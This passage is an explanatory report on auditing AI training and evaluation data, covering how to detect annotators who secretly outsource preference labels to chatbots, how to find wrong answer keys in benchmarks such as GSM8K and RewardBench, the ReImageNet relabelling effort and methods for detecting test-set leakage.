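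There is direct evidence that some annotators of AI training data use chatbots, but it doesn't show how many do. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who work on improving OpenAI's models. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the contractors had used it and shared an apparent termination letter. The staffing company Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox it removes anyone it catches using AI.

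The instructions for the people who check this work forbid AI detectors as unreliable and tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The signs they look for include repetitive words, chatbot-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so a contractor who copied a chatbot's choice, waited a few minutes and wrote the comment personally would show almost none of them. Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Those labels are useless as a record of human preference, but an audit that looks only for chatbot use would miss them because they involve no machine help.

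The practice goes back at least to 2023. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about the data company Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents list "GPT-generated thought processes" among the kinds of spam that contributors submitted.

### Detecting a machine from its choices

A long series of choices shows a style that a single choice does not. When choosing between responses, language models tend to favour longer, more complex and more confident ones. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on such habits. The detector measures properties of the two responses, such as length, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure, and uses a small language model to rate their style. A classifier then learns from examples how human and machine choices relate to these properties. The detector judges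 a batch of labels from one source by adding up the evidence from each label.

On HelpSteer3 preferences, the detector reached an F1 score of 63.9% for single labels and 85.0% for batches of 16. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, with a maximum of 100%. On a test with equal numbers of human and machine batches, a detector that caught 85% of the machine batches and wrongly flagged 15% of the human ones would have an F1 score of 85%. If only one batch in ten were machine-made, the same detector's precision would be 39%, so most of the batches it flagged would be human.

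How well the detector works depends heavily on the format of the labels. In the older HelpSteer2 data, annotators rate each response on several qualities separately, and the detector's F1 was above 99% with batches of only four. People and models evidently combine such ratings in different ways. HelpSteer3 has only one rating per pair, and when Li and colleagues reduced that rating to a choice of A or B, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. Many preference records contain only that choice.

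Li and colleagues also found that labels from larger models were usually harder to detect than labels from smaller models in the same family, and that labels from a mixture of models were harder still. On HelpSteer2, F1 fell as low as 66.9% when the machine labels came from several models. A real group of annotators would probably use a mixture, and the auditor wouldn't know which models to train the detector on.

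Agreement between annotators, the usual check on label quality, may reveal nothing. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement among annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers replaced one annotator at a time with a language model and tested whether alpha stayed within a set margin. It did for film ratings. They couldn't show that it did for statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but this doesn't establish that the model stood out. Preferences between chatbot responses are partly a matter of taste, like film ratings, so normal agreement statistics are weak evidence that no annotator used a model.

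### Looking for agreement that a chatbot cannot explain

Annotators who copy the same chatbot agree with each other, so *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much annotators agree beyond what a chatbot's answers can explain. The method is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with other people's when nobody knows the right answers.

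The auditor first has a language model answer the same questions, and then sorts the questions by its answer. All the pairs for which the model prefers response A go into one group, for example, and all those for which it prefers B go into another. Within each group, the auditor works out which combinations of answers two annotators give to the same question more often than chance would produce:

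$$\Delta_{h,l,k} = P(X_i = h, X_j = l \mid Z = k) - P(X_i = h \mid Z = k)\,P(X_j = l \mid Z = k)$$

$X_i$ and $X_j$ are the two annotators' answers, and $Z$ is the model's. If $\Delta_{h,l,k}$ is positive, the answers $h$ and $l$ count as agreeing in group $k$, and a function $T$ equals 1. Otherwise $T$ equals 0.

To score annotator $i$, the auditor picks a question $q$ that $i$ answered and another annotator $j$ who answered it too. Annotator $i$ gains a point if their answers to $q$ agree. The auditor then compares the answer $i$ gave to $q$ with the answer $j$ gave to a different question $q'$ from the same group, and takes a point away if those agree:

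$$T(X_{i,q}, X_{j,q}, k) - T(X_{i,q}, X_{j,q'}, k)$$

The annotator's final score is the average over many such comparisons, weighted by how common each of the model's answers is.

Suppose GPT-4 preferred A in every pair of some group. Two careful annotators each choose A for 70% of these pairs and B for the rest, and they agree on 80% of the pairs. Their answers to different pairs match 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time, the same rate as if they had chosen independently. Each scores the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. Two annotators who copied GPT-4 would choose A every time, so they would agree 100% of the time on both the same pair and different pairs, and score zero. Someone who clicks at random also scores about zero.

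The method's guarantees depend on how annotators cheat. To catch every kind of cheating, the auditor's copy of the model's answers must explain nearly everything that the cheaters' answers have in common with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition and found that it usually fails. Even when the same model answered the same questions several times, the answers had more in common than the auditor's copy could explain.

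A weaker condition is enough if cheaters only copy a model or click at random, on some or all questions. After the sorting, two honest annotators' answers only need to be more closely related to each other than a model's answers are to an honest annotator's or to those from another run of a model. This generally held when the auditor used the same model as the cheaters. In one set of preference labels, GPT-4's answers were more closely related to human answers than two experts' answers were to each other. After sorting by a separate set of GPT-4 answers, the two experts' answers were more closely related. If the auditor doesn't know which model the cheaters used, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest.

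The researchers tested the method on two existing datasets. One contained 3,459 social media comments, each judged by five Mechanical Turk workers for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other contained 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses, each with preference ratings from two ordinary annotators and two experts. Nobody knew which annotators had cheated, so the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheaters, who either copied a model's answer to every question, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer.

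The table shows the results with GPT-4 as the copied model. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Peer prediction without GPT-4's answers | Peer prediction with GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
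| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Using GPT-4's answers barely helps on the comments but helps a lot on preferences. It also makes the results more dependable. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, the older version of peer prediction scored 0.43 or less, so it tended to rank cheaters above honest annotators. The corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77. GPT-4's answers to half the questions were enough to beat the older version in nearly all cases.

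With a result of 0.85, a cheater still outscores an honest annotator about one time in seven. That is good enough for deciding whose work to check first, but not for throwing out a person's labels. The simulation may also differ from real cheating. It treats the original annotators as honest, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have cheated. Older statistical methods can do better when there are only a few cheaters or when each uses a different model. The weaker guarantee does not cover an annotator who reads both responses and then lets a chatbot change their mind.

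Auditing old data is also difficult because the auditor needs the model that annotators were using at the time. Anyone who has kept an open-weight model can still run it, but a company may have withdrawn a commercial model, and its successor may prefer different responses.

### The records an audit needs

All these methods require more than a list of winning and losing responses. The most useful records are the following:

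| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| A code for each annotator | Examine one person's labels together, and recheck them all if they look suspicious |
| Start and finish times | Find choices made faster than anyone could have read the responses |
| Written reasons | Run a text detector, and check whether the reason fits the responses |
| Several annotators' labels for the same pair | Use peer prediction |

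The annotator code matters most, because almost no detection method works on single labels. It doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. Paste logs and keystrokes would also be valuable, but developers can't recover them if the annotation software never saved them.

Each of these records has different limits. An annotator who takes four seconds to compare two long essays hasn't read them, but may have clicked at random rather than used a chatbot. A reason that a text detector flags as machine-written is suspicious, but detectors make errors, and some people make their own choice and then have a chatbot explain it, especially in a second language. Peer prediction requires the individual scores from before any filtering, because a filter like NVIDIA's may have discarded the honest ones.

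If these records are missing, the date of the labels may be enough to decide, since few annotators could have outsourced a choice to a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. For later data, a developer can have new annotators relabel a random sample under supervision, then compare how often the old and new labels match a chatbot's choices. Suppose the new labels match in 65% of pairs and the old ones in 68%, while two runs of the chatbot match each other in 95%. The formula for estimating the machine-written share of a corpus also works here, and gives an outsourced share of (68 − 65) / (95 − 65), or 10%. But a small difference between the two groups of annotators can change this estimate a lot. If the old annotators' own choices would have matched the chatbot's in 67% of pairs, the true share is under 4%.

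People's preferences are unstable enough to make this a serious problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed two preference datasets and found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may also shift labels systematically. Old and new labels can therefore differ for purely human reasons.

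Annotators who recheck a preference label should choose without seeing the old one. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their preference for the opposite one, so asking annotators to confirm their old choices would be a very weak audit.

No AI laboratory appears to have published an audit of this kind on its own older preference data, though some may have done such audits privately. The reanalysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, who are outside researchers, measures inconsistency rather than machine help. Mercor's statement to Cox covers the removal of workers from projects but not what happens to the labels they had already delivered.

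### When annotators are allowed to use suggestions

Some projects deliberately show annotators a model's suggestions. The developer then knows which model was involved and can save what it suggested, unlike when annotators secretly outsource their work to a model. The suggestions may improve factual labels, but the final label is no longer an independent human judgement, even if a person approved it.

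Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of AI suggestions on 410 annotators. In the main part of the experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Some worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or as highlighted options. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

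When annotators worked without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. When the suggestions were on the screen, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. Annotators still followed the suggestions when told that they came from AI. Full agreement among the five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were highlighted, so a developer who used agreement to measure quality would have thought the labels were much better.

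GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators did feel more confident in their answers when they had the suggestions.

Labels from this process make the model behind the suggestions look better than it is. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when the gold labels came from the unassisted majority and 0.79 when they came from the majority that had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. Llama 3.1 70B's suggestions went to a separate group, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

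The higher score could partly reflect better labels, if GPT-4 pointed out themes that people would otherwise have missed. The experiment can't rule this out, because the themes are a matter of interpretation and there is no correct list. But the test no longer shows how well the model agrees with people who haven't seen its answers, which is usually what the developer wants to know. The suggestions would also have changed the study's findings about vaccination. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which someone based the decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

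These were crowdworkers on a highly subjective task, and experts may be harder to sway. A developer can measure the effect in any project by having some annotators label a random share of the items without suggestions. If the two sets of labels differ noticeably, the unassisted ones are safer for testing any model that supplied suggestions. For older datasets, the developer needs a log of what each annotator saw. Without one, the developer has to ask new people to relabel the test items.

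## Wrong answers in benchmarks

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems developers have used since 2021 to compare language models. In one problem, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the model has to work out how many they eat in 30 days. The right answer is 240, but the answer key gives 150, apparently because its writer counted only one apple a day for Nancy. A later multiple-choice version has the same key and doesn't include 240 among the options, so a model that solves the problem can't get the mark. Land and Bikel found this error with a method that picks out suspicious questions without reading them.

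Anyone can see that 150 is wrong without knowing who or what wrote it, so this kind of mislabel is easier to prove than a machine's help in producing a preference label. But it is hard to find among thousands of correct items.

### From trained classifiers to patterns of answers

Confident learning, an early method, comes from image classification. The auditor trains a classifier on the labelled images and has it predict the class of images it hasn't seen. If it assigns an unusually high probability to "dog" for an image labelled "cat", a person checks the label. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used this method to find label errors in ten popular test sets. The method needs classes with many examples each, and exam questions have none, because option B in one question is unrelated to option B in the next.

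For exam questions, auditors can study how different models answered. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, started from a table of which models matched the key on which questions. They assumed, as most leaderboards do, that a model's average score sums up its ability. From this they derived the probability that model $i$ matches the key on question $j$:

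$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - z_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing human exams. Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every question, so models that match the answer key on one question should also tend to match it on the others. If more able models do worse on a question than less able ones, something is probably wrong, possibly the answer key.

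Truong and colleagues tested three measures for finding invalid questions: the correlation between the results on a question and the models' total scores, the question's average correlation with every other question, and a coefficient that compares such relationships with chance variation. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. All three measures found these questions faster than a search for disagreement among models did, but each missed some that the others found.

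The team then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with other questions and had experts examine the 50 most suspicious in each. The experts included two medical professionals and a native speaker of Thai. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had a real flaw.

Truong and colleagues count ambiguous questions and grading errors as flaws, along with wrong answer keys. On a GSM8K problem about popsicles, the automatic grader accepted "7" and rejected "7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were flawed, but the fault was in the grading for 93% of them, and only about one question had a wrong key. Some errors predate the benchmark. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software apparently misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options.

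These statistics can also flag questions whose marked answers are correct. If a benchmark tests two unrelated skills, models that are good at one may be bad at the other, so a question can correlate negatively with the rest. Someone still has to read each flagged question to check whether its marked answer is wrong.

### Comparing two response curves

The Rasch model assumes that a sufficiently able model will match the key on any question, which is false if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel's method uses a more flexible curve for the probability that model $m$ matches the key on item $i$:

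$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

As before, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. The parameter $a_i$ sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. A very weak model matches the key with probability $c_i$, which is often the chance of guessing right, and an arbitrarily strong one matches it with probability $d_i$, the ceiling. The ceiling should be close to 1 if the key is right and close to 0 if the key is wrong, since better models then increasingly choose a different answer.

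The ceiling of the fitted curve is a poor way to rank items by how suspicious they are. Of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999, so the ceiling could hardly distinguish among them. The fitting procedure also sometimes reached a bad solution. For one mislabelled item, it gave a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious.

Land and Bikel therefore fit two curves to every item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0, and compare how well they explain the models' answers:

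$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

The log-likelihood $\ell_i$ is the average, over all models, of the log probability that the fitted curve gives to each model's actual result. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. A positive $\Delta\ell_i$ means the curve for a wrong key fits better than the curve for a right one.

Suppose that ten weak models have to choose between two responses and five of them match the key, as they would by guessing. The result then depends on what ten strong models do:

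| Strong models that match the key | Best fit with ceiling 1 | Best fit with ceiling 0 | $\Delta\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | −0.51 | −0.61 | −0.10 |
| 1 of 10 | −0.61 | −0.51 | +0.10 |
| No strong models available | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

With a ceiling of 1, the curve can't fall as ability rises, so if only one strong model matches the key, the best fit is a flat line at 30%, the overall match rate. With a ceiling of 0, the curve can drop from 50% to 10%, which fits much better. Without strong models, both curves fit equally well, because models that can only guess give the same answers whether the key is right or wrong.

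This is why the method works better as models improve. Each new model that can solve a question adds evidence about its answer key, and an auditor only has to add the new answers to the old ones. Truong and colleagues found a similar trend with their own statistics, which became more precise as they included newer and larger models, though the number of models grew at the same time.

Land and Bikel applied the method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of these (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) require a model to pick the best of several responses. The other three are GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. The 114 models date from 2023 to 2026 and range from very small to the strongest then available. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities using only the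 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, so that wrong answer keys would not distort the estimates.

Of the top 100 items, 98% had a wrong key, compared with 95% of the top 200. Both figures exclude items that GPT-5.4 judged to have no single best answer. Only 3% of the items the method did not flag were mislabelled or ambiguous. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key is much simpler and came fairly close, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Counting disagreement among all the models gave 73.5%. The strong models evidently provide most of the information, and the curves add a modest improvement.

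However, the method needs many models. Precision in the top 100 stayed at 97% with 57 models but fell to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. The smaller panels still ranged from weak to strong models, so the drop came from having fewer of them. With seven models, simple disagreement did slightly better than the curves. For their own method, Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new ones every quarter.

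The comparison also can't handle items on which every model gives the same answer. Land and Bikel set these aside before fitting, but on 27 of them, every generative model on the panel gave an answer that differed from the key. They checked those 27 by hand and found that 22 had a wrong key. In the other five, the choice was a matter of taste.

Many of the errors come from rules that benchmark makers applied mechanically. For the hard items in RM-Bench, the makers paired a shortened good response with a long, well-formatted one containing a planted mistake, to test whether reward models prefer style to substance. Sometimes the shortening removed the answer. When the request is how to make escargot, the "good" response is a one-sentence summary and the "bad" one is a complete recipe. The method flagged 32% of the hard chat items.

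Other errors spread from one benchmark to another. In one calculus problem, the task is to find the length of the curve along which a hawk's dropped prey falls. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question and listed 198.7 metres as correct. JudgeBench copied the question and its answer, so a model tested as a judge must prefer a response that ends in 198.7 to one that ends in 202.7 to be marked right, although both are wrong. A model that matches such wrong answers unusually often, as one reward model did, may have learned them in training.

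### An agent that reads every task

Patterns of answers can show that an item is faulty but not what the fault is. Identifying the fault requires reading the task, and Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to do this in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their system first collects a benchmark's files and puts them into a standard form. Claude Opus 4.7 then examines each task's instructions, tests and recorded answer, and reports any problem with evidence and a suggested fix. It rates a problem as major if it makes the task unsolvable.

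The agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major problem in 25.7% of them and only minor problems in another 15.1%. Major problems were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and most common in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). Mathematics problems usually have a numerical answer that a simple program can check. Safety benchmarks often rely on complicated grading instructions or on another model's judgement.

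The share of wrong answer keys must be well below 25.7%, because that figure also covers faulty instructions, missing software and tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty instructions accounted for 65% of the major problems in mathematics. In one of the system's examples, the task is to sort records, but the test accepts only descending order by a field not named in the instructions. The recorded solution may be correct, and changing the key would not fix the problem.

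To estimate precision, reviewers checked 56 of the major problems by hand. The agent was fully right about 73% of them and at least partly right about 91%. Sensitivity is harder to measure. One test used 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed. The system found 14 of them, using an older version of Claude but with access to records of models' earlier attempts. On benchmarks that the agent audited both with and without such records, reading the task alone revealed only about half of the major problems that the fuller audit found. The large audit did not use such records, so a clean result from it is weak evidence that a task is sound.

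### Labelling ImageNet again

A benchmark's maintainers can also relabel every item instead of searching for suspicious ones. ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark for image recognition, has 50,000 validation images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as "pier" or "barbershop". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 images. Seven annotators received in-house training, worked on groups of related classes, and settled difficult cases with the researchers in a group chat.

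About 12% of the original labels were wrong. That appears to include the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from the 1,000 classes. A third of all images contain objects from more than one class, so even a correct label is often an arbitrary choice.

The team had expected to write the guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly during the work. At first, annotators had to label every visible object. Some objects were so small that people could recognise them only by zooming in and guessing from the context, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team therefore limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. It also added tags for toys and drawings, because of questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and a tag for reflections. The annotators are now going through the images a second time with the final guidelines. Volkov and colleagues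 conclude that nobody can label a dataset of this size properly in one pass, because annotators discover many of the problems only while labelling.

ImageNet's errors also affect newer test sets that reuse its images or its list of classes. Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six sets that apply the old classes to new images. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. On ImageNet with its new labels, the rate was 2% to 5%, depending on the classes, which is a rough estimate of how often the two models make the same mistake. On the six sets, it was 5% to 15%. From the difference, the team calculated that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch and at least 433 of the 7,500 in ImageNet-A are mislabelled.

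These lower bounds hold only if the models make shared mistakes equally often on both kinds of image. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, and in ReImageNet both models did worse on toys and drawings than on ordinary objects. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because they had fooled an image classifier. Some of the supposed label errors in these two sets are therefore probably the models' mistakes.

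### Do corrected keys favour models?

Most of these methods rely on models somewhere, which invites an objection:

1. Models help to correct the keys that later judge models.
2. Models share mistakes.
3. Some of these shared mistakes get into the corrected keys.
4. Corrected keys therefore favour what models already believe.

**Models help to correct the keys, but their influence varies.** Land and Bikel use models to choose items for review, and treat the result as a list to check rather than a set of new keys. ImageNet's annotators saw model predictions but made the decisions themselves. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) counts a label as wrong on a model's verdict alone. Its audit flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three on only 38. The models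 differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, so the number of errors depended heavily on which model was the judge.

Different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models tended to agree more, even when different companies had made them. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

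Wrong answer keys inflate these figures, however. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. If 5% of a test's keys are wrong, a model that knows 95% of the answers would lose about as many marks because of wrong keys as because of its own errors. This may partly explain why accurate models appear to make similar mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, detected shared mistakes without relying on an answer key. They asked models to judge claims in opposite pairs, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions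 alone were enough to show that at least 11% were false.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but 9.8% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would lower the 9.8% in this example to 8.2%. In their experiment, the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read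 the judgements in another way.

The evidence is mixed on whether mistakes that models share get into the corrected keys. In Land and Bikel's study, GPT-5.4 was on the panel that flagged the items and also judged whether the flags were right, which could have biased the results. When they removed it from the panel, the ranking stayed almost identical (rank correlation 0.999) and precision in the top 100 remained 98%, so GPT-5.4's own answers did not drive the result. But as they acknowledge, removing one model out of 114 can't reveal a mistake that most of the others share.

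A detection method can flag a correct answer key as wrong, as may have happened with GPQA Diamond. Experts wrote its questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly before it was included. Land and Bikel assumed that the answer keys were right, but their method still flagged six of 165 items, all of them false positives if the keys are right. On these items, weak models answered almost at random and strong models chose the same plausible wrong option, which is the pattern a wrong key would produce.

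A simple majority of models is even less reliable. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used ten models to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged questions on which most of the models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with a search tool then examined 998 of these questions. It found that the key was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653, so replacing each key with the majority's answer would have spoiled more than twice as many keys as it fixed.

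Human reviewers are a safeguard if they reject bad suggestions. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in an earlier stage of the ImageNet project. They took images on which the annotators' new label had contradicted the original one, and gave annotators four candidate answers without naming their sources: the original label, the new label, GPT-4o's prediction and SigLIP 2's prediction. When GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, annotators accepted its answer in about half of the cases, including those in which they only added it to the existing label.

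The annotators didn't always accept GPT-4o's answers, and its reputation can't have swayed them because they couldn't tell which answers came from it. But Kisel and colleagues didn't test how often annotators would accept a plausible wrong answer, so nobody knows how many of the accepted answers were right. GPT-4o's accuracy on these difficult images rose from 34% to 55% after the review. Better labels could explain this rise, but so could labels that had moved towards the model's answers.

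An earlier result from the same project is more reassuring. GPT-4o gained 6 percentage points when the team first replaced the original ImageNet labels, before annotators had seen any of its predictions, so that gain can't come from annotators copying it. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet gained much less, probably because they had learned its labelling patterns, including the mistaken ones. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) also reports that correcting labels in text benchmarks substantially raised models' scores. But a group of language models flagged the errors, so the higher scores alone don't show that the new labels are right.

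Corrected keys can also favour models when the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose 50 keys in a test of 1,000 questions are wrong, and a strong model answers 40 of those questions correctly but gives the same wrong answer as the key on the other ten. An auditor who checks only the questions on which the model disagrees with the key can correct the 40, and the model rightly gains 40 marks. The other ten errors remain, so the model keeps ten marks for wrong answers. The auditor could find some of these errors by also checking a random sample of the remaining questions.

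The objection is weak for an answer key like the one for Marin's apples, because anyone can check the arithmetic. It is much stronger when reviewers can't solve the problem and have only the models' arguments to go on. Outside evidence helps in such cases. The annotators of ImageNet traced one photograph, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, to a wildlife biologist in Utah and confirmed that it showed a sidewinder. For a programming task, an auditor can run the code. Volkov and colleagues themselves warn that treating agreement among models as a measure of label quality could entrench current models' biases.

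### Questions with no single right answer

An ambiguous question can produce the same pattern of answers as a wrong key. In another GSM8K problem, James hires a carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the next costs 15 dollars, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The key is 75 dollars, which is right if the last two hours cost 30 dollars each. If the price doubles every hour, the total is 105 dollars, and every frontier reasoning model on Land and Bikel's panel gave that answer. Land and Bikel classify the item as ambiguous. If a developer changed the key to 105, models would get credit for reading an unclear sentence the way models usually read it. The circularity objection is strongest here, because no further evidence could show that 105 is right.

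Benchmark makers sometimes create the ambiguity. A question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, asks how viruses most commonly kill cells, and the keyed answer is that they induce the cell to destroy itself. When the makers of MMLU-Pro expanded the question from four options to ten, they added one in which the virus multiplies until the cell bursts, which textbooks also support. In the multiple-choice version of MATH, all 16 flagged items that Land and Bikel reviewed had two options with the same mathematical content. In one item, the two options differed only by a space in the underlying code.

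To tell ambiguous items from wrong ones, a reviewer has to check both whether the answer key is defensible and whether another answer looks better. Models don't always get this right. In their own review, Land and Bikel found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed the key when both answers were acceptable. They also found that ambiguous items were more common further down the ranking.

Rescoring is usually enough if the answer key is wrong. The question about Marin's apples also needs a new option, so models have to answer it again. For an ambiguous question, the developer can accept every defensible answer and rescore, or rewrite the question and rerun it. Rewriting the carriage problem would take only a few words.

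ReImageNet counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of an image's valid labels, which makes the test easier, so its scores aren't directly comparable with older ones. Volkov and colleagues therefore also made 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one labelled object. Models scored roughly 10 to 14 percentage points lower on these crops than on whole images, partly because cropping removes some of the context.

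Some benchmark items cannot be fixed. One pair in RewardBench consists of two slogans for an environmental charity, and a reward model is marked correct only if it scores "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" higher than a more poetic alternative. Both slogans are reasonable, so the developer should drop the item.

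## Leaked test items and the audits of SWE-bench

Reading a test question closely can reveal a wrong answer key but not whether the question leaked, so an auditor checking for leakage has to examine the model or its training data.

### How auditors look for leakage

The main methods need different kinds of access, and each can miss something:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a clean result doesn't rule out |
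|---|---|---|
| Searching for matching text | The training data | Paraphrased copies |
| Canary strings | The training data or the model's answers | Copies without the string |
| Probability tests | The model's probability for each token | Traces that are too weak or that later training has hidden |
| Comparison with new items | The model's answers and new items of equal difficulty | Leakage that didn't change the score |
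| Recitation | The model's answers | Items the model learned from but can't recite |

Text search is the most direct method, but outsiders can rarely use it because most leading developers keep their training data secret. Text search also misses paraphrases, as *LastingBench* (2025) points out. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes how paraphrases get into training data. A developer may reword test items on purpose to raise a score without getting caught, or a model may accidentally train on web discussions of the questions or on another model's output that closely resembles them. Even an exact match can't prove that the item affected the model's answer, as Ulurmak and Kurban note in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

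A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Before training, developers can search for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. But people who copy questions into a forum or a blog post usually leave the string out.

Probability tests rely on the fact that a model finds familiar text less surprising. One of them, Min-K%, looks only at the least likely tokens in a text, for example the bottom 20%, and averages their log probabilities:

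$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $L$ is the set of least likely tokens, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives token $x_t$ after reading everything before it. Unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, so a high average suggests that the model has seen the text. The signal can be weak in modern models, according to research summarised in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), and many companies no longer give outsiders these probabilities.

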